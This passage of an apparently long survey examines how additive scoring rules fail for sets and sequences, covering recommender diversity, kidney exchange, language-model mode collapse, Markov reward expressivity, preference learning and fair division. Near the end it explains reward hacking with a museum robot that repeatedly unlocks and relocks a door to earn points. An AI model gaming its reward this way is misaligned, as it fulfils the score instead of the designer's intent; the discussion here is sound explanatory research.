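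All three methods treat items as substitutes, so they can make the selection worse when the items are complements. A left shoe and a right shoe look almost the same, so a rule that penalises similarity would tend to pick only one of them.

Field evidence on varied lists is mixed. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a ten-day test with about 400,000 users. The click rate was 0.54 per cent for the existing system and 0.34 per cent for a version that used a determinantal point process with personalised quality scores. The service's own measure of diversity rose by 12 per cent, as expected from a method that selects for variety, but this doesn't show that users valued the variety.

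The fall in clicks is more informative, though a click rate can also mislead. If users in the news example click on every relevant article, they click on 60 per cent of the all-A list and 50 per cent of the mixed list, although the mixed list serves more people. A fall of more than a third is still a reason to suspect that the new lists contained many things users didn't want.

A list can also be made more varied with little loss of accuracy. *HiGR* (2025) describes a recommender at the Chinese technology company Tencent that generates a list as a whole. In an offline test, removing the part of the training that rewards variety within a list reduced measured variety from 0.62 to 0.59 and left accuracy nearly unchanged. However, the change in variety was small, and offline tests can't show how users would have responded to lists they never saw.

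### From pairs of patients to sets of transplants

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney they can't use. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors, and a computer program chooses a whole set of swaps at once. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested whether the public's judgements about individual patients could guide that choice.

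They first asked 100 people which characteristics an allocation policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then described eight fictional patients, each either 30 or 70 years old, a light or heavy drinker before diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people imagined having a single kidney to give and chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

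Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that respondents choose patient i over patient j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ is patient i's weight. The young, healthy light drinker received a weight of 1, the next-highest patient 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003.

These weights measure how often people agree, not how much they care. A ratio of about four to one between the top two patients means that roughly four in five respondents would choose the first. If everyone chose the first patient, even because they thought that patient only very slightly more deserving, the ratio would have no upper limit. Freedman and colleagues point out that the four-to-one ratio doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important.

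Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets that reach this number, it selects the one whose patients have the highest total weight. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of patients got a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, patients with the best profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Almost all of the change was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

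The survey had no questions about the number of patients, such as whether two with the best profile should come before three with a lower one. Freedman and colleagues therefore considered it inappropriate to use the weights for such decisions. Putting the number of transplants first avoids using the weights this way, but it still settles the question by ranking any three patients above any two.

The survey didn't include comparisons between sets of equal size either, and the program relies on the weights to choose between them. Suppose it can save either the patients ranked first and last or those ranked second and third. Under the survey weights, first and last have the higher total, 1.003 to 0.339. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced weights with the same order, which give second and third the higher total, 1.997 to 1.993. A ranking of individuals doesn't determine whether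 the outer or the inner pair is better.

In the simulations, almost the same proportion of each type of patient was matched under both sets of weights. Choices of this kind must therefore have been rare or have balanced out, although individual patients may still have gained or lost.

Nobody asked respondents about the mix of patients either. Someone who would give a single kidney to a 30-year-old rather than a 70-year-old might still want some of a hundred kidneys to go to older patients. Total weight can't represent that preference, because it favours the younger patient in every such tie, however many young patients are already in the set.

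### Training on one response at a time

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Many then use a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a single response, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on average. The average score of fifty responses is their total divided by fifty, so this is again an additive rule. Under this rule, no set of fifty responses ranks above fifty copies of the highest-scoring one.

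Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, the best balance between score and penalty gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where π₀(y) is its probability in the starting model, r(y) is its score, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

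Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time starts with a 50 per cent chance of calling time a river, 30 per cent a thief and 20 per cent a weaver. If all three score the same, the chances do not change. If the river scores 1 and the others 0.9, a penalty strength of 0.1 raises the river's share to 73 per cent, and a strength of 0.02 to more than 99 per cent.

Under the formula, every response keeps some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that the penalty prevents collapse. In the last case, however, the thief appears only once in about 250 responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score itself causes the collapse, which would explain why it persists even when developers tune the penalty carefully.

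Repeating the same response can be better than varying it when each user receives only one. Suppose 60 per cent of users want answer A, the rest want B, and the model can't tell them apart. Always giving A satisfies 60 per cent of them. Giving A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. Scoring responses one at a time leads to the better policy here. It fails when one user asks for several suggestions and keeps getting the same one, or when people care about variety across the population, perhaps because they don't want students across the country to all use the same metaphor.

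### How similar the responses are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to 25 language models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored the similarity of the responses on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models produced the same motto word for word.

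Jiang and colleagues use randomly paired responses as a comparison, and these have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of those pairs answer different requests, so they would differ regardless of how varied a model was. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So some of the repetition is real, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

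Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 per cent of them. They note that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and that the original study didn't ask any people for metaphors.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' responses with people's on three creative tasks. The models' responses mostly fell within the range of human responses but covered less of it than an equally large sample of people did. When several models were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less than the one before, and the pool still covered less than the human sample. A user who consults several models for variety may therefore get less than she expects.

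### Rewarding sets of responses

Several recent methods score a response partly by the other responses to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called Darling. The model generates several responses, and a classifier predicts which of them mean the same thing. The reward for each response is its quality multiplied by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.

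Suppose a model writes four jokes of quality 0.9, and two of them make the same pun. Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The remaining two jokes get the full 0.9. A joke of quality 0.7 that differed from all the others would also get more than either of the jokes that share a pun.

Li and colleagues compared Darling with a standard method that rewards only quality, using the same prompts and reward model. In the table, quality is the win rate on a standard test judged by another language model, and variety is the average number of different answers per prompt.

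| Model | Training | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | none added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | none added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Training with Darling produced both better and more varied responses than training on quality alone. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training and so find better answers.

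One of their examples shows why more variety isn't always better for the user. A shopper asks for a single website to check for a leather wallet. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times, while the Darling version suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. The shopper sees only one answer, so the variety helps her only if the new answers are better for her than "Amazon".

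A reward for a whole set also doesn't determine how much credit each response should get. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies a set's average success by its diversity and gives every member the same credit, so a poor response gets more credit when the other responses in its set are good. *SPIRAL* (2026) scores many subsets of the responses and credits each response with the average score of the subsets that contain it.

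Other methods reward a set for the different needs it can meet. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) judges responses on several criteria, draws different weightings of those criteria, and scores a set by its best response under each weighting. If the set is large enough, the optimal set includes every response that is the single best under some weighting. This is Kreps's formula with weightings in place of moods. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly justifies variety as rational when a designer is unsure which reward is right.

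For questions with several valid answers, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model list a fixed number of candidates in one response and rewards the model for each valid candidate. If a question has one valid answer, the reward depends only on whether the list contains it.

Set-level rewards can also fail. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to cover many perspectives on a question. Without a separate reward for distinct perspectives, the model wrote longer responses that raised its coverage score but added little that was new. When that reward had too much weight, distinctness rose by only 1 or 2 per cent and coverage fell substantially.

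### Where the variety goes

If scoring responses one at a time were the main cause of repetition, most of the loss of variety should occur when developers train a model on scores or preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a version from every training stage. They measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the original text-prediction model.

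| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, Think and Instruct, most of the loss of variety occurred while the model was imitating examples, before anyone scored its responses. The version trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of its variety, even though that training scores each response separately. It was also less accurate, solving 50 to 61 per cent of school maths problems, against 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

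Imitation doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that further training on examples can move models towards the right level of variety, whether they start out too uniform or too varied. In Olmo's case, the narrow range of examples is a more likely cause of the loss of variety than imitation itself. The Think model imitated only two other models. The Instruct model started from Think's imitation stage and regained some variety after imitating a wider range of answers.

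Some of the loss of variety is an improvement, because it comes from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The share that remained was 57 to 64 per cent on maths problems and 83 per cent on instructions with checkable requirements.

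Li and colleagues found that scoring single responses can still cause a large loss of variety by itself. Training on quality alone reduced the number of different answers from the smaller Llama model from 5.28 to 2.08, while training with Darling preserved it. The two methods also normalise rewards differently, so Darling's set-level reward may not explain the whole gap.

The type of score may explain why Olmo lost so little from reinforcement learning alone. Much of that training used pass-or-fail checks, which give all correct answers the same score and so, by the formula above, leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Li and colleagues used a reward model that gives finer scores, so one good answer can score slightly higher than another and displace it.

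Those fine differences may not reflect what people think. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and found that reward model scores correlated less with the average rating when people considered the responses about equally good. This suggests that training can favour one response over another for reasons few users share. It doesn't prove that reward models are worse at scoring such responses, because correlations tend to fall whenever the range of quality narrows.

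Models may also repeat one answer when no answer is better than the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice among options, models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time. It links this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Scoring each response separately can't detect the repetition, because each repeated answer is acceptable on its own.

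Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how developers use a finished model is not enough to restore variety, but they tested this by switching off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the responses they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas did not rise reliably, so prompting may mainly spread responses more evenly over ideas the model already produces.

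The Olmo results may also understate the effect of scoring. Some of the models that wrote its example answers had probably been trained on scores for single responses. If that training narrowed their answers, Olmo could have learned the narrowness by imitating them, and the loss would appear in the table under imitation.

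## Scoring steps when what matters is the whole course of action

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step and receives a number, called a reward, after each step. By trial and error, it learns to act so that its rewards add up to as much as possible. A course of action with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is an extension rule whose items are steps. The designer scores the steps, and the sum ranks every course of action. If chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises the average total.

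### Two doors

Suppose a robot looks after a museum hall. Visitors enter by the front door and leave by the back, so the doors should end up both locked or both unlocked, and the museum doesn't mind which. The robot sets the front door first. Let F(L) and F(U) be the scores for leaving the front door locked or unlocked, and B(L) and B(U) the scores for the back door. Matching doors must beat mismatched ones, which requires:

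- F(L) + γB(L) > F(L) + γB(U)
- F(U) + γB(U) > F(U) + γB(L)

The front door's score cancels in both lines, leaving B(L) > B(U) in the first and B(U) > B(L) in the second. No scores can satisfy both, whatever the discount factor. The totals for the two matching outcomes also always add up to the same amount as the totals for the two mismatched ones, so scores that put one matching outcome first put the other last.

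A designer who is equally happy with both doors locked or both unlocked might give the robot a point for each locked door, and the robot would lock both. But if the front door jams open, the robot still locks the back door to earn the one remaining point, and visitors walk into a dead end.

The fix is to score the back door 1 if it matches the front door and 0 otherwise. If the robot can't see the front door from the back, the robot's state must include a record of what happened there. The robot still maximises a sum, but "lock the back door" is now two items, one for each state of the front door.

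With ten doors in a row, scoring each door separately takes 20 numbers, while scoring each one given the full record of the earlier doors takes 2,046. Recording only whether the earlier doors are all locked, all unlocked or mixed reduces this to 54. But to use this shortcut, the designer must already know which feature of the history matters.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares other ways to express a ranking of the same shape. One is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the stage of a task and sets the rewards accordingly. Another is to apply a nonlinear function to the total reward. With a point for each locked door and no discounting, (total − 1)² gives 1 if both doors are locked or neither is, and 0 if only one is. Formulas in temporal logic, such as "the agent eventually reaches A", can also express the ranking,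 though they can't express some rankings that ordinary rewards can.

### Which tasks rewards can express

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, and must convey it through Markov rewards. They consider three kinds of task:

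- a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state
- a partial ranking of policies
- a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

Rewards express a task if the totals from the starting state reproduce Alice's set or ranking. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks of each kind can't be expressed with rewards, using a counterexample with the same structure as the two doors. Rewards also can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the state includes only the agent's position, or separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

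Suppose Alice accepts any outcome with at least one of two doors locked. If the three acceptable outcomes must have equal totals, locking a door can't add to the total, so leaving both unlocked ties with them. If they only have to score higher than leaving both unlocked, one point for each locked door is enough.

For a given environment and task, a computer can find suitable rewards or prove that none exist. Each policy's total is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so Alice's requirements become linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. She has to know the environment, though, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even when no single set of rewards works in both.

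Abel and colleagues used this method to test random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another, and drew 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. Fewer sets were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more, and more were expressible when these policies didn't have to tie. The results show that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, but they don't show how often such tasks occur in practice.

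The two-door result assumes that the description of the state is fixed, so it no longer holds if the designer can add the front door's position to that description. Abel and colleagues keep the description fixed partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that rewards based on full histories are hard to learn.

### When a ranking of histories reduces to a sum

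Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's preferences over histories, and over lotteries between them, and ask when Markov rewards can represent these preferences. Their theorem requires five conditions. The first four are the standard ones for expected utility. Two of them are that the ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. The other two are:

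- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. (This differs from the condition of the same name for sets.)
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already give every history a utility. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility it brings, but calculating that change may require the entire history. The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this need. Putting the same step t in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the person's preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. A preference satisfies all five conditions exactly when some Markov rewards r give

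u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u is utility and h is the rest of the history.

The museum's preferences about the doors violate the fifth condition. The museum wants the back door locked if the robot has locked the front door, and unlocked if the robot has left the front door unlocked. The first step therefore reverses the preference between the two futures, and multiplying by a discount factor that is never negative can't reverse a preference. So the two-door task still can't be expressed, even if the discount may differ from step to step.

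People also seem to violate the fifth condition in ordinary choices. *Subjective functions* (2025) summarises experiments in which people preferred rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments added up to less. With a discount factor of 0.9, payments of 3, 2 and 1 are worth 5.61, while payments of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 5.23. To respect the preference for improvement, a designer could record the last payment in the state and reward increases.

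She might also reject independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. Plan A delivers 20 parcels a day and breaks one, and plan B delivers 50 and breaks two, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the vans go out. Plan A then averages 10 deliveries and half a breakage, and plan B averages 25 deliveries and one breakage. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example. Whether the limit or independence is at fault depends on why the firm set the limit. If each breakage just costs money, the firm should subtract that cost and drop the limit.

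Before the five conditions, Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities. But a designer may care how the robot would respond to a fire alarm, even in a building where the alarm never rings.

### Combining objectives that discount differently

Even if each of several objectives is a discounted sum, their combination may not be. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

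| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so she plays again. She ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Suppose each objective satisfies the expected-utility conditions, every objective affects the combined ranking, and their discount factors may differ. Then no combined ranking that ignores history can satisfy the expected-utility conditions, rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences.

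If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the combined ranking depends on work alone, so postponing both plans by a day must shrink the difference between them by work's factor, 0.9. If the plans differ only for play, the factor must be 0.5, and the combined ranking can't have both factors.

The fix is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working every day from then on is worth 2.70, and playing one more day before working is worth 2.68, so the person works as planned. The agent only has to store one extra number per objective instead of the full history.

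Pitis himself questions the premise of dynamic consistency, which lets the first day's preferences govern all later days. This is hard to defend if the later days belong to another generation. He proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. In one example, the person's tastes shift over ten days towards occasional play. If past weights fade slowly, the best plan is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, about 3 per cent less than the 3.2 from playing once and then always working.

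A designer could also use a single discount factor for every objective. That removes the conflict, but it overrides at least one objective's original discount factor unless they were all the same already.

### Learning step scores from comparisons

Often an algorithm infers the step rewards from people's choices between pairs of short segments of behaviour, so nobody writes the rewards by hand. The usual assumption, known as *partial return*, is that people add up the rewards in each segment. Their choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney survey, where a segment whose rewards add up to S has a weight of e^S.

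Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so partial return predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, but most viewers would surely prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge segments by *regret*, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When nothing happens by chance,

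regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the most the agent could still earn from a given state. The segment towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4. If a segment's weight is e^−regret instead, the predicted probability of choosing the first segment is 98 per cent.

To compare the two assumptions, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return, with a prediction error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing scores 0.69 on the same measure, so both models left much of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

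With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than acting at random without them.

Partial return can also miss information that determines the best behaviour. Adding two points to every step's reward turns the robot's −1 per step into +1. This doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but the robot now does best by never reaching its goal.

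If people judge courses of action by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up the rewards of each step, the numbers it learns measure how far each step falls short of the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake. These numbers depend on the surroundings. For example, a step east loses nothing while the goal is to the east, but a robot that treats the learned number as a reward may keep going east after someone moves the goal.

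Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that regret assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, when they may not know what it is. They instead assume that people add up a segment's rewards and estimate how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. Their algorithm outperformed several others in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, but success in training is only weak evidence about how people judge.

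Another approach is to change people's answers to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People followed the chosen model closely when they saw the relevant sums or regrets, or when they were trained in it. Rewording the question worked only for some models and settings. In a follow-up where people had to apply their training to a new task, the training failed for one model, perhaps because of fatigue.

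Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. That makes sense in an experiment that assigns people a reward for each step. But if a museum manager wants the doors to match, training her to add up scores for separate doors would hide that preference from the algorithm.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial return for segments because it doesn't match human judgements, and compares complete courses of action instead, which makes it harder to tell which step deserves the credit. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects people's reasons along with their choices, but still assumes that the choices follow discounted sums of rewards.

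Replacing partial return with regret doesn't solve the two-door problem, because regret is also calculated from a reward for each step. *RLAF* (2025) learns rewards that depend on history, but it gets its comparisons from an automaton rather than from people, so someone has to specify the relevant history in advance.

### Wrong scores, loopholes and missing history

A robot may also leave the doors in the wrong state because a score is wrong. Suppose the museum always wants both doors locked at night, but the designer accidentally gives a higher score for leaving the back door unlocked. Correcting that score fixes the fault.

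If she gives the robot a point each time it locks a door, it can earn more points by unlocking and relocking the same door all night. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Here too, a suitable Markov reward exists, such as a point for each door locked at closing time.

When the museum wants the doors to match, no separate scores are right, so choosing them more carefully can't help. In a small, known environment, the method of Abel and colleagues can determine whether any rewards express the task. If so, the designer should change the scores; otherwise, she should change what the state records.

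The faults can also occur together. A designer who can't express "matching" may settle for giving a point for each locked door, and the robot with the jammed front door then earns its highest possible score by locking the back door, which is the wrong thing to do. Human feedback about that mistake might teach the robot to leave the back door unlocked. If the corrected reward still doesn't depend on whether the front door is locked, the robot will keep leaving the back door unlocked even after someone fixes and locks the front door.

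## Asking about sets and deciding with what is known

The museum could have prevented the robot's mistake by telling it one more fact, that the doors should match. An heir, a student or a bidder may have many such facts to report, and nobody can rank every set. A compact way to describe how items combine helps, as does asking only about the sets that affect the decision.

### Compact descriptions

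Course Match, the mechanism Wharton adopted for assigning courses, uses one such description, with a score for each item and an adjustment for each pair. For ten items, this takes 10 scores and 45 adjustments, or 55 numbers, while valuing every non-empty set separately takes 1,023. Adding a term for each group of three raises the total to 175. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* covers the general form, a sum of terms over small groups. Such sums can represent complete rankings compactly when most of the groups don't affect one another.

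The shopper values a hat at 8, either shoe alone at 1 and the pair at 20. Four nonzero numbers describe her preferences: a score of 8 for the hat, a score of 1 for each shoe, and an adjustment of +18 for having both shoes. These numbers give the right choice whether she may take one item (the hat) or two (the shoes).

People may not use such a language even when they have it. In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) report that students in Budish and Kessler's experiment could adjust 300 pairs of courses. They adjusted 1.08 on average, and at least half adjusted none. Either their preferences were close to additive or the task was too much for them.

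Someone who finds numbers hard can make statements about importance instead. Bouveret, Endriss and Lang proposed *conditional importance networks*, which are lists of statements such as "if I have A and don't have B, I would rather get C than D". The shopper could write:

- Without the left shoe, I would rather get the hat than the right shoe.
- With the left shoe, I would rather get the right shoe than the hat.
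- Without the right shoe, I would rather get the hat than the left shoe.
- With the right shoe, I would rather get the left shoe than the hat.

The language also assumes that more is always better. Three items form eight sets, counting the empty one, and 28 pairs of sets. Her four statements settle 26 of these pairs. For example, two shoes rank above the hat alone, because they rank above the hat with one shoe, which ranks above the hat alone. The two pairs left unranked are one shoe against the other, and the hat with one shoe against the hat with the other. She finds the two sets in each pair equally good.

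Under the formal definition in *Encoding monotonic multi-set preferences using CI-nets* (2016), a statement must hold whatever unmentioned items the person adds to both sides. So if the shop also sells scarves, the shopper has committed herself to the same four answers with a scarf in the bag. She can limit a statement by mentioning the scarf, and with enough statements she can express any strict ranking in which more is better. In the worst case, though, she needs a separate statement for almost every comparison.

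*Conditional preference networks* give each feature of an outcome a small table that shows which value the person prefers, given the values of the features it depends on. These networks suit the museum better than the shopper. She always prefers having an item to not having it, so every table would show that same preference, and none would show whether she prefers the hat to a shoe.

The museum can write that the back door should match the front and the front should match the back. These tables form a loop, and a network without a loop can't represent the museum's preference because one door would need a fixed preference. For example, if the front door is better locked whether or not the back door is locked, the network ranks the dead end that the museum wants to avoid, "front locked, back unlocked", above "both unlocked".

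*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013) notes that even networks with loops can't express every ranking, because there are fewer networks than rankings. With two doors, there are 16 ways to fill in the tables and 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) adds statements about which feature matters more, and when. A traveller might say that a short journey matters more than the airline if she has to give a talk the next day. Every addition gives people more to learn, and Maly thinks that learning such a language is already too much to ask in many cases.

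### Why no short questionnaire always works

Suppose an auctioneer wants to divide items between two bidders so that their total value is as high as possible. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that always finds such a division must also reveal a price for every bundle. With L items there are 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, so this takes at least as much communication as one bidder's complete valuation, which for 30 items is more than a billion numbers.

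Suppose that whatever bundle Bob gives up, his loss equals Ann's value for it. Every division is then equally good. But if Ann valued one bundle slightly more, the only best division would be the one that gives her that bundle, so the auctioneer can't skip any bundle.

The proof holds even if the bidders are honest and the auctioneer already knows the best division and only has to prove that it is best. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. Selling everything to one of two bidders as a single lot guarantees at least half of the possible value, but guaranteeing any larger share takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

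All this applies to procedures that must work for every possible valuation. Particular cases can be far easier, since a bidder needn't value a bundle once earlier answers show that it can't be part of the best division. Some types of preference are easy in every case. If the items are substitutes in Kelso and Crawford's sense, one price per item is enough, though diminishing returns alone don't guarantee this. If all the items are identical, finding the exact optimum can take as many numbers as there are items, but the number of bits needed to approximate it to any chosen precision grows only with the logarithm of L.

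Nisan and Segal conclude that enormous communication can be avoided only by knowing beforehand what kind of preferences the bidders have. This applies to software that talks to bidders as well as to paper forms. A language model may need fewer questions because it can predict what people usually want, but the quality of the division then depends on how accurate the prediction is.

### Fair shares with incomplete rankings

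An executor can sometimes be sure that a division is fair without knowing how the heirs rank every share. A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to her own. In *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences*, Bouveret, Endriss and Lang (2010) study the case where each heir has ranked only single items. They assume that more is better and that preferences are responsive, which gives a partial ranking of shares for each heir. A division is *necessarily* envy-free if it is envy-free under every complete ranking of shares that fits these partial rankings. It is *possibly* envy-free if each heir has at least one such complete ranking under which she envies nobody.

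In their example, Ann ranks four items a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and Bob ranks them in the opposite order. If Ann gets {a, b} and Bob gets {c, d}, both get their two favourites, so the division is necessarily envy-free. If Ann gets {a, d} and Bob gets {b, c}, it is only possibly envy-free, because Ann will envy Bob if she finds b and c nearly as good as a and has little use for d.

Divisions that are possibly envy-free are easy to find. An heir who doesn't get her favourite item needs at least two others, because with only one she will certainly envy whoever has the favourite. If n heirs have k different favourites, at least n − k heirs don't get theirs, so the estate must contain at least 2n − k items. Bouveret and colleagues show that this number is enough. For example, four heirs with two different favourites need six items.

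The necessary version is much stricter. It can be met only if all heirs have different favourites and the number of items is a multiple of the number of heirs. Even then, a suitable division may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard in general. *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) shows that this can be decided quickly for two heirs, even when they rank some items as equal.

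"Necessarily" covers only the set rankings that the executor has agreed to consider. If c and d are a pair of shoes, Ann may envy Bob for having both, even though the division that gave her a and b passed the test. The result can also depend on whether the executor considers all responsive rankings or only those that come from adding up scores.

In an example from Aziz and colleagues, an heir ranks four kinds of item A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and gets one of each, while a second heir gets three As and a third gets five Bs. Some responsive rankings put the first heir's share above both of the others, but no scores for the items add up to that ranking. Her share is worth at least as much as three As only if an A is worth less than one and a half Bs, and at least as much as five Bs only if an A is worth more than two Bs.

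### Asking when the answer matters

In another of their examples, Ann ranks the items a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and Bob ranks them b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d. Both put d last, so one of them must get fewer of the three better items, and no division of all four can be necessarily envy-free. The executor has to ask something. Each heir's ranking leaves ten pairs of shares open, but two questions are enough:

- He asks Ann whether she prefers {a, d} to {b, c}. If she does, he gives her {a, d}, and Bob gets his two favourites.
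- If she doesn't, he asks Bob whether he prefers {b, d} to {a, c}. If he does, Bob gets {b, d} and Ann gets {a, c}, which she prefers because a beats b and c beats d.

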